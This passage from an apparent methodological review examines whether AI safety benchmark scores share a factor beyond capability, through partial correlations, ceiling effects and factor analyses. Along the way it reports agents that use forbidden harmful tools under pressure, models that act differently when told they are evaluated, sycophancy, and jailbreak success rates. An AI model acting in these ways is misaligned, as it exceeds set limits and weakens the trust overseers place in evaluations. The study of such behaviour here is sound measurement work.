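Resampling gives a more realistic interval but does not show where a correlation comes from. To investigate that, researchers can split each score into a part shared by all of a developer's models and a part specific to each model. Linguists do something similar because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) added language families to an analysis of two grammatical features, which greatly improved the fit. The features were correlated across families, but the analysis could not establish whether they were also correlated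 within them. Similarly, an analysis of language models could easily show that some developers produce models that are safer in every respect without showing whether safety properties are correlated among a single developer's models.

### Curves and ceilings

The essay *Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work* explains that controlling for a variable usually means adding it to a linear approximation. If two safety scores both follow a curve as capability rises, the curved part stays in their residuals and can make them correlate even when capability is all the scores share. For example, if a straight line through capability explains 64% of the variance in each score, and the same bend in both curves explains another 9%, removing the line leaves a partial correlation of 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25. The partial correlation is −0.25 if one curve bends upwards and the other downwards by the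 same amount.

Converting scores to ranks fixes most of this, but not if many models are tied at the ceiling. As an extreme example, suppose two safety scores depend only on capability, and the more capable half of the panel gets full marks on both. The ranks on each score then rise with capability rank before levelling off. A straight line explains 87.5% of their variance, and the remaining 12.5% is identical for both scores, so the partial correlation controlling for capability is 1. Random noise would lower this correlation but would not remove the error.

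Ceiling effects can also hide a real relation, because tied scores conceal differences between models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a partial correlation of +0.72 between two tests, one of which measured resistance to jailbreaks. When that test used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of the 22 models refused every request, and the correlation was only +0.50. Averaging over three kinds of jailbreak left no model at the ceiling and raised the correlation to +0.72.

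Another approach is to model the curve directly. Kearns used a formula from item response theory, a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

The curve relates a model's score to its ability θ, where β is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty, and c is the guessing level, which is 0.25 for questions with four options. Solving for θ turns the curve into a straight line by replacing each score with log((score − c) / (1 − score)), with some scaling. On a four-option test, improving from 45% to 55% then adds 0.61 units, while improving from 85% to 95% adds 1.25. The transformation improved the fit of Kearns's ordinary factor model, reducing its RMSEA from 0.088 to 0.062. However, it cannot handle a perfect score or one at or below the guessing level, so a benchmark that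 most models have already mastered remains a problem.

### When capability is part of safety

If capable models are safer because they are capable, adjusting safety scores for capability removes that benefit. Suppose a safety score loads 0.8 on capability. A model that moves from one standard deviation below average capability to one above it should gain 1.6 standard deviations on that score, but its residual would not change. A developer that made its models safer purely by making them more capable would therefore show no progress after adjustment.

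Scores alone, however many there are, cannot show whether capability makes models safer or only better at taking tests, since either would raise safety scores in step with capability. Finding out would take an experiment, such as improving a model's understanding of the consequences of requests and checking whether it behaves more safely in situations unlike any benchmark. Partial correlations are useful for testing whether safety scores share something besides capability, but they are a poor basis for choosing the safer of two models, because a user benefits from safe behaviour whatever its cause.

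Causation can also run the other way. Suppose that truthfulness and robustness to reworded questions are unrelated, but each helps a model answer the questions on capability benchmarks. If both correlate at 0.4 with the capability score and at zero with each other, the partial correlation is:

(0 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = −0.19

Among models with the same capability score, robustness contributes less to the score when truthfulness contributes more. Adjusting for capability thus creates a negative correlation between two unrelated properties. A weak negative correlation after adjustment is therefore poor evidence that improving one safety property harms another.

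### An adequate test

A convincing test would start with a set of capability benchmarks that contains no safety benchmarks. The set should cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, with several tests of each so that a latent factor model can estimate the noise. The analysis should report how the results change with the assumed reliability of the capability score, the use of linear or nonlinear adjustments, and the number of capability dimensions removed.

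Each of the four safety properties needs at least two measures, and preferably three, that use different scoring methods, such as one judged by a model and one scored by a fixed rule. If a single model judges every safety test, its leniency towards a certain style of answer will raise some models' scores on all of them. Correlations between different properties scored by different methods are the most informative. Changing the judge is also a useful check. *Safety, or Just Capability?* replaced one of the two scores behind the +0.72 with a refusal rate judged by another developer's model, and the correlation fell only slightly, to +0.67.

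Researchers should choose the scoring rules before they see any correlations. The same audit compared how well models recognize unsafe agent behaviour with how well they avoid blackmail and leaks. After adjustment for capability, the correlation was +0.41 when the recognition score counted correctly identified harmless cases and −0.46 when it counted correctly identified harmful ones. Neither correlation was statistically significant with 18 models, but a researcher who chose the scoring rule after seeing them could have reported either.

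The rules should also cover missing and invalid results, since these are rarely random. On one test in the audit, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models and tended to be higher for more capable ones. Two models had no usable result on one of the tests behind the +0.72 correlation. If both had scored 0.90 out of 1 for safety on that test, the correlation would have fallen to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90.

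The panel should include as many developers as possible, and the confidence intervals should come from resampling developers. If 12 developers can provide at most about 62 independent models, a study could reliably detect a partial correlation between two properties only if it were about 0.35 or larger. For a weak factor, testing whether the average partial correlation across all pairs of properties differs from zero would be more realistic.

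The analyst would then fit and compare three versions of the equation for safety scores. The first has only capability and test-specific parts, the second adds separate narrow factors for groups of safety tests, and the third is the bifactor model with a general safety factor. A better check than goodness of fit is to estimate the loadings on some developers' AI models and use them to predict the scores of other developers' models. Good fit alone is not enough because Hardy and colleagues could fit flexible statistical models well even after shuffling questions between benchmarks. Leaving out individual AI models at random would be too easy a test, because closely related models would still be in the data.

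A general factor and narrow factors would produce different correlations in those new models. If all six residual correlations between properties are 0.3, the average of a model's truthfulness and calibration residuals should correlate at 0.37 with its harmlessness residual. If truthfulness and calibration instead form one cluster, and harmlessness and jailbreak robustness form another, that correlation should be zero.

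## How closely each safety property follows capability

The more closely two safety scores follow capability, the less of the correlation between them needs another explanation. Ren and colleagues made the broadest measurement of how closely safety scores follow capability, using open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024.

They calculated Spearman's correlation between the 26 models' capability scores, which came from capability benchmarks alone, and their scores on each safety benchmark. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

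They call a capability correlation low if it is below 0.40. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills. By these standards, about half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. The table gives the main results and those for 27 base models.

| Property | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
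|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | +0.81 | +0.70 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | +0.82 | +0.70 |
| Robustness to tricky questions | ANLI | +0.82 | +0.75 |
| Robustness to altered questions | AdvGLUE | +0.66 | no overall figure |
| Calibration (correlation with accuracy) | Brier score | +0.96 | +0.99 |
| Calibration (correlation with accuracy) | RMS calibration error | +0.20 | +0.03 |
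| Harmlessness | HarmBench, plain requests | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Jailbreak robustness | HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Model-written questions | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −0.89 | −0.91 |

ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations. ANLI contains reasoning questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. Sycophancy means giving the answer the user seems to want. WMDP tests knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model scores as safer when it gets more answers wrong.

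With only 26 models, most of these figures are imprecise. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA and from −0.63 to +0.08 for human-written jailbreaks. The true intervals are wider, because the models come from only eight developers and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. So TruthfulQA clearly follows capability in this panel, but jailbreak robustness might have no relation to it.

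### Truthfulness and honesty

Ren and colleagues' result for TruthfulQA depends heavily on how the test is scored. In the multiple-choice version, a model has to pick the true answer, which takes enough knowledge to identify it or at least rule out the false ones. In the free-form version, the model writes a sentence or two and GPT-4o judges the reply. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it contains no falsehood, but not as informative.

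Among chat models, the free-form truth score had a correlation of 0.33 with capability, which rose to 0.73 when the score was combined with informativeness. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, which takes little knowledge, while a true and informative answer usually requires some. Among base models, the correlation fell from 0.75 for truth alone to 0.50 for the combined score, partly because the more capable ones gave fewer informative replies.

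Other tests of false claims vary just as much. HaluEval tests whether models can recognize hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported claims, in text that another model wrote. Among chat models, scores correlated with capability at 0.89 for dialogues, 0.34 for summaries and 0.18 for answers to questions. Adjusting a "truthfulness" score for capability would therefore remove most of the variation in the dialogue version and hardly any in the question-answering version.

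A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, even if it is untrue. A weak model that repeats a popular myth because it hasn't learned otherwise is therefore untruthful but not dishonest. Measuring honesty takes two steps that a standard accuracy test leaves out: establishing what the model believes, for example by asking the same question in several neutral ways, and then checking whether the model contradicts that belief when it has a reason to.

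The sycophancy test comes closer, because it measures whether a model's answer follows the user's preference. Ren and colleagues suggest that such tests could help separate honesty from accuracy. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and avoiding sycophancy. But a sycophantic answer is not necessarily a lie, since the model may have no firm belief to contradict. Capable models may also be better at working out which answer the user would like, in which case the test partly measures that skill.

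### Robustness and harmlessness

AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an older collection of language tests, and adds typing errors, paraphrases and distracting sentences. The capability correlation was 0.66 for the altered questions and 0.62 for the originals. The alterations therefore did little to separate robustness from general language ability. AdvGLUE++, a successor with stronger attacks, had a correlation of 0.46.

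This follows from scoring robustness as accuracy on altered questions. A model that answers 90% of the original questions correctly and 80% of the altered ones scores higher than a model that gets 60% on both, even though the alterations lowered only the first model's accuracy. Measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy would remove most of this advantage, although the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score.

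Jailbreak tests gave very different results. Besides human-written jailbreaks, Ren and colleagues tested prompts that an attacking model had repeatedly rewritten and character strings optimized to make models comply. The correlations between capability and resistance to these two attacks were −0.43 and −0.28, respectively. For plain harmful requests, which test harmlessness rather than jailbreak robustness, the correlation was −0.18. None of these correlations suggests that capability alone makes a chat model harder to misuse.

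Among base models, the correlations were much more negative, at −0.66 for plain requests and −0.79 for human-written jailbreaks, probably because these models have had little or no training to refuse. A capable base model can continue a harmful prompt with usable instructions, while a weak one produces text too muddled to count as harmful. Refusal training weakens the correlation because it lets capable models score well too, and developers differ in how much refusal training they do.

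A study that combined base and chat models could therefore find a false safety factor. Chat models would refuse more harmful requests and resist more jailbreaks than base models of equal capability, so the residuals of the two scores would be correlated. Chat models would tend to be worse calibrated, however, since Ren and colleagues found that their RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average. The residuals would partly measure which models had received chat training.

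### Two measures of calibration

The largest contrast in the table is between two measures of calibration. Calibration correlated with accuracy at 0.96 when measured by the Brier score and at 0.20 when measured by root mean squared (RMS) calibration error. Both compare a model's confidence with its results, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy.

For a single answer, the Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 80% confident gets 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower is better. (For multiple-choice questions, the full version averages the squared differences over all the options.) Let c be the model's confidence and p(c) the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct. The average score then splits into two parts:

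Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c) × (1 − p(c))

The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part, the refinement term, does not depend on whether the stated confidence is right. It is largest when half the answers at a given confidence are correct and zero when all of them are correct.

Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is 80% confident in every answer and gets 95% right. It is underconfident by 15 percentage points, yet its Brier score is much better, at 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. When models differ widely in accuracy, the refinement term can easily outweigh the calibration error, so the Brier score mostly ranks them by accuracy.

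Ren and colleagues found almost the same contrast in 44 image classifiers, with correlations of 0.985 for the Brier score and 0.15 for RMS calibration error. They recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models. The Brier score remains useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy then changes little.

The 0.20 correlation for language models applies only to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation between RMS calibration and accuracy was 0.39 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.48 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. The PIQA figure is above the study's own threshold for a low correlation. Ren and colleagues also adjusted the models' confidence with temperature tuning, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. The correlations then fell to −0.08 on MMLU, −0.07 on PIQA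 and 0.31 on MedQA. Much of the link with accuracy on MMLU and PIQA therefore seems to have come from general over- or underconfidence, which one setting can correct.

A safety property's correlation with accuracy on one test can differ from its correlation with the capability score. MMLU accuracy correlated with the capability score at 0.83. If calibration correlates with MMLU accuracy at 0.20, its correlation with the capability score could be anywhere from −0.38 to +0.71. It would be about 0.17 if calibration were related to capability only through MMLU accuracy, but the published figures don't show whether that is the case. Anyone adjusting calibration for capability would have to calculate this correlation directly.

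### What capability alone implies for pairs of scores

If two safety scores have nothing in common except capability, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For TruthfulQA and ETHICS, that product is 0.812 × 0.822 = 0.67. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs from the chat-model panel.

| Pair of safety scores | Correlation implied by capability alone |
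|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and ETHICS | +0.67 |
| Avoiding sycophancy and lacking dangerous knowledge | +0.59 |
| Harmlessness and jailbreak robustness | +0.06 |
| TruthfulQA and harmlessness | −0.15 |
| TruthfulQA and jailbreak robustness | −0.25 |
| TruthfulQA and avoiding sycophancy | −0.54 |

Avoiding sycophancy and lacking dangerous knowledge correlate at +0.59, and both scores are higher in less capable models. A small model may not recognize what the user wants to hear, and it also knows little about weapons. Counting both scores as safety would produce a factor that mainly measures a lack of capability but could easily be mistaken for a safety factor.

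Capability can also hide a real safety factor. If, among equally capable models, those that avoid sycophancy also tended to do better on TruthfulQA, with a partial correlation of +0.50, the raw correlation between the two scores would still be −0.33. Given how each score correlates with capability, even a partial correlation of +1 would give a raw correlation of −0.11. For TruthfulQA and ETHICS, the raw correlation would be at least +0.34 even with a partial correlation of −1. In both pairs, capability determines the sign of the raw correlation, so the sign is not evidence for or against a safety factor.

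For the four properties as a group, the result depends on how each is measured. With TruthfulQA, RMS calibration error, plain harmful requests and human-written jailbreaks, the six implied correlations average −0.05. Capability would then be a poor explanation for positive correlations in all six pairs. If AdvGLUE replaces the jailbreak test and the Brier score replaces RMS calibration error, the average rises to +0.25. In this example, the first set would need little adjustment on average, while the second would show fairly strong positive correlations between truthfulness, robustness and calibration even without a safety factor. (Both averages treat the correlation between calibration and accuracy as if it were a correlation with the capability score.)

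These products are approximations, because curved relations and noise in the capability score can make the actual correlations differ from them. The capability correlations also have sampling error. For TruthfulQA and sycophancy, the product is −0.54, but multiplying the ends of their 95% intervals gives a range from −0.24 to −0.76.

Ren and colleagues report how closely each safety score follows capability, but they give no correlations between safety scores, because their correlation matrices cover only capability benchmarks. The paper therefore doesn't let us compare the implied correlations with the actual ones, or tell whether the safety scores share anything besides capability.

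### Tendencies under pressure

Moral knowledge and moral behaviour can relate to capability in opposite ways. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, more capable models tended to score higher on moral knowledge but behave worse in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that offer chances to seek power or cause harm (a rank correlation of about −0.50). However, MACHIAVELLI scores barely differed between models. A rank correlation takes into account only the models' order, so the differences in their behaviour may be too small to matter.

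In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such tendencies separately from skill. Each test gives an AI agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain its consequences. When the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message attributing the failure to the underlying system. The test then sends increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or a shortage of resources, and records whether the agent switches to the harmful tool.

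The harmful tool needs no input, so even a fairly weak agent can use it. This means a model cannot look safe merely because it lacks the skill to do harm. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks, which cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

Sehwag and colleagues describe general capability as "largely decoupled" from the tendency to choose the harmful tool. Models' propensity scores varied widely. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the models tested, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. Both were among the most capable models of their time, so capability differences are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

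A low correlation with capability does not show that a test measures safety, because random scores would also have a low correlation. On this benchmark, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. The benchmark's residual could therefore reflect how a model reacts to alarming words as well as how it weighs harm. If another safety test also used obviously dangerous names or phrases, the two residuals might correlate for that reason alone.

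### Jailbreak robustness in newer models

The correlation between capability and jailbreak robustness can change sign from one set of models to another. It was weakly negative among the chat models of 2023 and 2024. *XL-SafetyBench* tested ten leading models available in early 2026 and found a pooled correlation of −0.47 between general knowledge and attack success, so the more knowledgeable models tended to resist more attacks.

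Subtracting model and language averages removed that correlation, so much of it depends on which ten models were in the panel. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 92.0% against Llama 4 Maverick and 98.8% against Mistral Large 3. With so few models, three or four developers' choices could determine whether capability appears to help or hurt safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also found inconsistent correlations among models from the same developer.

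Models with nearly equal knowledge can also differ greatly in robustness. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, GPT-5.4 scored 84.6% and A.X-K1, a model from the Korean company SKT, scored 82.4%, a difference within the margin of error. But attacks in Korean succeeded 45.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 90.0% of the time against A.X-K1. Nearly all of the gap in attack success would remain in the residuals after adjusting for knowledge.

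*XL-SafetyBench* also tested 27 models built for particular countries or languages, and some of them looked safe because they could not follow the attack. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French model, succeeded only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. It answered 21.6% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The benchmark gives both knowledge scores and attack success rates for nine of these models. Across all nine, the two correlate at +0.65, meaning that more knowledgeable models tend to be easier to attack. The correlation drops to −0.06 without CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, a Turkish model that also scored below chance. Nine models is a very small sample, and comparing them across languages is rough, but the example shows how the weakest models can create a capability correlation by themselves.

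These results suggest that the relation between capability and attack resistance could change direction as capability rises. Very weak models resist attacks because they cannot give a useful answer, somewhat stronger ones comply, and the strongest may resist because their developers trained them to. Converting scores to ranks would not straighten such a curve. Harmlessness scores probably follow a similar curve, so the residuals of the two scores could correlate even after a rank-based adjustment for capability. Counting incoherent replies separately, as *XL-SafetyBench* does, removes at least part of the problem.

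The benchmark's published scores also allow a rough capability adjustment for two safety measures, jailbreak robustness and cultural sensitivity. The cultural sensitivity test checks whether a model detects a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums to someone in France, where they are associated with death. Across the 100 model-language combinations, the two measures correlate at about 0.66. General knowledge correlates at 0.47 with jailbreak robustness and 0.84 with cultural sensitivity, so if it were the only link between them, they would correlate at only 0.39. The partial correlation, controlling for general knowledge, is about 0.55.

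That would be a strong shared component if it held up, but the 100 combinations come from only ten models. Treating the ten as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.9. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 are also at or near the bottom on both measures. Without adjustment for knowledge, the correlation between the models' average robustness and average cultural sensitivity is 0.74 for all ten models but only 0.27 for the seven whose weights are not public.

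## Factor analyses of safety benchmarks

Several studies have correlated safety scores with one another without first removing capability. The earliest, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models on 16 sets of tasks. Where possible, it measured accuracy, calibration, robustness to perturbed inputs and toxicity on the same questions. It produced HELM, the collection of scores that Burnell and colleagues later factor-analyzed.

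Accuracy and robustness were very strongly correlated on every set of tasks. This is partly because Liang and colleagues defined robustness as accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each question.

Calibration had no stable relation to accuracy or robustness. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. Since the robust models were nearly always the accurate ones, robustness and calibration would appear to be parts of one safety factor on OpenBookQA but negatively related on HellaSwag.

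In HELM, toxicity had an average correlation near zero with the other measures. This is only weak evidence that toxicity is independent of them, because nearly all the models had toxicity rates close to zero on these tasks, and small differences are mostly noise. Few of the 30 models were instruction-tuned, so HELM also contains almost no information about refusals, which most later safety benchmarks count.

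### Eight benchmarks and three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) carried out what they believe is the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks. They tested 192 chat models from 36 developers on eight benchmarks. The models ranged from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and each answered every question once. The researchers then dropped the questions on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

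The table lists the benchmarks, how the study scored them, and the factor each belonged to. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the replies.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Scoring | Questions | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM | 438 | Refusal strictness |
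| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | LLM judge | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge | 1,318 | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching fixed phrases | 520 | Contextual harm |
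| Health-ORSC | Handling risky health requests safely | Matching fixed phrases | 200 | Contextual harm |

In the first of two stages, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted an item response curve to each benchmark separately, like the one Kearns used but without a guessing level. This gave each model an ability, θ, on that benchmark, and each question a difficulty and a discrimination. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of the rewarded response rises with ability. "Ability" only means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, which on HarmBench is refusal. Unlike a simple percentage, θ gives more weight to questions with high discrimination.

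Estimating thousands of discriminations from fewer than 200 models is unreliable. When the study split the models into random halves, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised this to 68%.

The result was a table with one row per model and eight abilities per row. The second stage was a factor analysis of this table, using the 134 models with a valid score on every question. The analysis allowed the factors to correlate.

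A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index, which measures how much better a factor model fits than a model with no correlations, was 0.88 for two factors and 0.97 for three. Values above 0.95 usually count as acceptable, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the three-factor model.

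For comparison, one factor explained 75% of the variance in the ten capability benchmarks of *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. The direction of the loadings is a more important difference. When the study fitted a single dimension directly to the individual questions, HarmBench loaded at +0.92, SORRY-Bench at +0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. A general safety factor would raise all three scores, but this one increases refusals, which improves a model's results on harmful requests and worsens them on harmless ones.

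The correlations between benchmarks show the same opposition. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. The average correlation across all 28 pairs of benchmarks is only 0.10.

Among the factors, refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. Taken at face value, the second correlation means that how readily a model refuses does not predict how truthful it is.

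### What the three factors measure

The evidence for at least two factors is much better than the evidence for exactly three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and the RMSEA never indicated a close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions to the individual questions and tested how well each predicted the responses of AI models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of those responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Two dimensions did best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and use the third factor to describe additional structure.

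The factor names should also be read with caution, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out. Half of the truthfulness factor is Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests and correlates at 0.52 with TruthfulQA. The correlation of 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness therefore doesn't measure how refusing relates to giving true answers. TruthfulQA on its own correlates at −0.56 with AHB, so models that refused more of AHB's disguised harmful requests tended to give fewer truthful answers.

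The factors also line up exactly with the scoring methods. A large language model scored only the four benchmarks in the refusal factor, and fixed-phrase matching was used only for the two contextual-harm benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. This could be a coincidence, but AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests and would seem to belong with HarmBench. Phrase matching can miss refusals in unusual wording, which would make the AdvBench and Health-ORSC scores correlate for a reason unrelated to harm. Each benchmark had only one scoring method, so the study cannot show whether the scoring methods produced the factors.

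Scoring is less likely to explain the opposition between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a judge that favored some models would raise their scores on both.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not report how any of the factors relates to capability or model size, but one of their experiments shows that refusal strictness can change without capability changing. To test whether they could detect models that behave differently during evaluations, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Giving this instruction on every question raised the models' HarmBench ability by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. The models' weights did not change, so differences in refusal strictness between models need not come from differences in capability, though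 the two could still be correlated.

### One factor within one kind of test

A single factor looks much stronger when every test is of the same kind. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed responses to MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the next one, and they required a ratio of 3 to treat the data as one-dimensional. They conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, because models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. On a similar benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

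The MultiJail result is consistent with the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. It supports a factor for refusing harmful requests, which is what "safety" means in the conclusion. It is not evidence about truthfulness, calibration or over-refusal, because MultiJail doesn't test them.

The panel's 61 entries also come from only 16 models, most of them run at four randomness settings. The share of unsafe responses reached 28.1% in the Grok family but never exceeded 11.8% in the other four model families. The factor may therefore mostly separate some Grok models from all the other models.

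Zhang and colleagues simulated responses generated from a single known factor. The first principal component captured only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. The share of variance that a factor explains therefore depends on how noisy the scores are as well as on how much the tests have in common. Noise affects totals over hundreds of questions, like the abilities in the eight-benchmark study, much less than it affects answers to individual questions.

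### Benchmarks for the same concept

Scores on a refusal benchmark should correlate more strongly with scores on other refusal benchmarks than with scores on reading benchmarks. Desai and colleagues checked this for 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what the creators said each one measured. Four groups covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven covered safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). The 53 models came from 31 families, and the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

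They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, and four whose scores depended too much on answer format. One of the latter, bAbI, had instructions to reply with a single word, although 52 of its questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions. The main analysis used the remaining 48 benchmarks.

The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap between safety and capability was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so weak older models do not explain it.

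The disagreement may be due to poor measurement, or to a word like "bias" covering several unrelated things. BBQ questions, for example, describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. One of the DecodingTrust tests has the model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from attributes including race and gender, and compares the predictions across groups. Better reasoning should raise a model's BBQ score, while knowing more about real income differences could make it do worse on the DecodingTrust test. The correlations are consistent with this. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and the DecodingTrust score correlated more strongly, but negatively, with knowledge benchmarks.

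At the category level too, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts (a difference of 0.04, ignoring signs). For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. Desai and colleagues followed HELM in classifying TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, so none of their seven safety concepts includes truthfulness.

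Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. The correlation was −0.51 among the earlier models and −0.30 among the later ones. It was slightly stronger overall, at −0.48, when a different LLM judge scored four of the benchmarks. The opposition in the eight-benchmark study therefore holds across more than one panel and more than one judge. The weaker correlation among later models may mean that developers have become better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the two halves of the panel have only 27 and 26 models.

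Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question. For each pair, they predicted held-out answers from either one trait shared by both benchmarks or a separate trait for each, and measured how much the separate traits improved accuracy. The gain was 0.012 for capability benchmarks that test the same concept, 0.032 for safety benchmarks that test the same concept, and 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal. The shared-trait model assumes that a higher level of the trait improves both scores, so it cannot represent a single trait that raises one and lowers the other. The 0.062 gain therefore does not show that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason but do not mention reversing over-refusal.

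### Shared formats and shared scores

Benchmarks can also correlate because they ask questions or score answers in similar ways, which is called a method effect. The clearest example in Desai and colleagues' data comes from tests of gender and racial bias. The average correlation between gender and racial bias scores on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias themselves, scores for the same kind of bias should have correlated more strongly.

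To measure the effect of scoring, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free responses scored by an LLM judge), the coefficients were 0.28 for shared format and 0.14 for shared concept. When they distinguished only LLM-judged benchmarks from all others, the coefficients were 0.53 for format and −0.06 for concept. They conclude that LLM-judge scoring predicts similarity better than shared concept does.

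The coefficients make that conclusion look more secure than it is. In this comparison, every LLM-judged benchmark is a refusal benchmark, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use an LLM judge. The split between judged and unjudged benchmarks is therefore almost the same as the split between refusal and capability. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks correlate with each other because of general capability, but the regression treats this correlation as an effect of their shared lack of an LLM judge. The one exception, a multiple-choice version of a refusal test called SG-Bench, supports a method effect because it clusters with other multiple-choice tests, and it correlates at 0.50 with law-school reasoning questions. But choosing the safer of two options is a different task from declining to help, so format and content change together even here.

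Scoring rules can also make scores on other benchmarks depend on how readily a model refuses. Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer on questions with an objectively correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, where wrong answers count as safe. A model can therefore appear to lack dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer. A factor analysis could then find a link between WMDP and refusal benchmarks that is caused only by refusals.

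### What capability could be hiding

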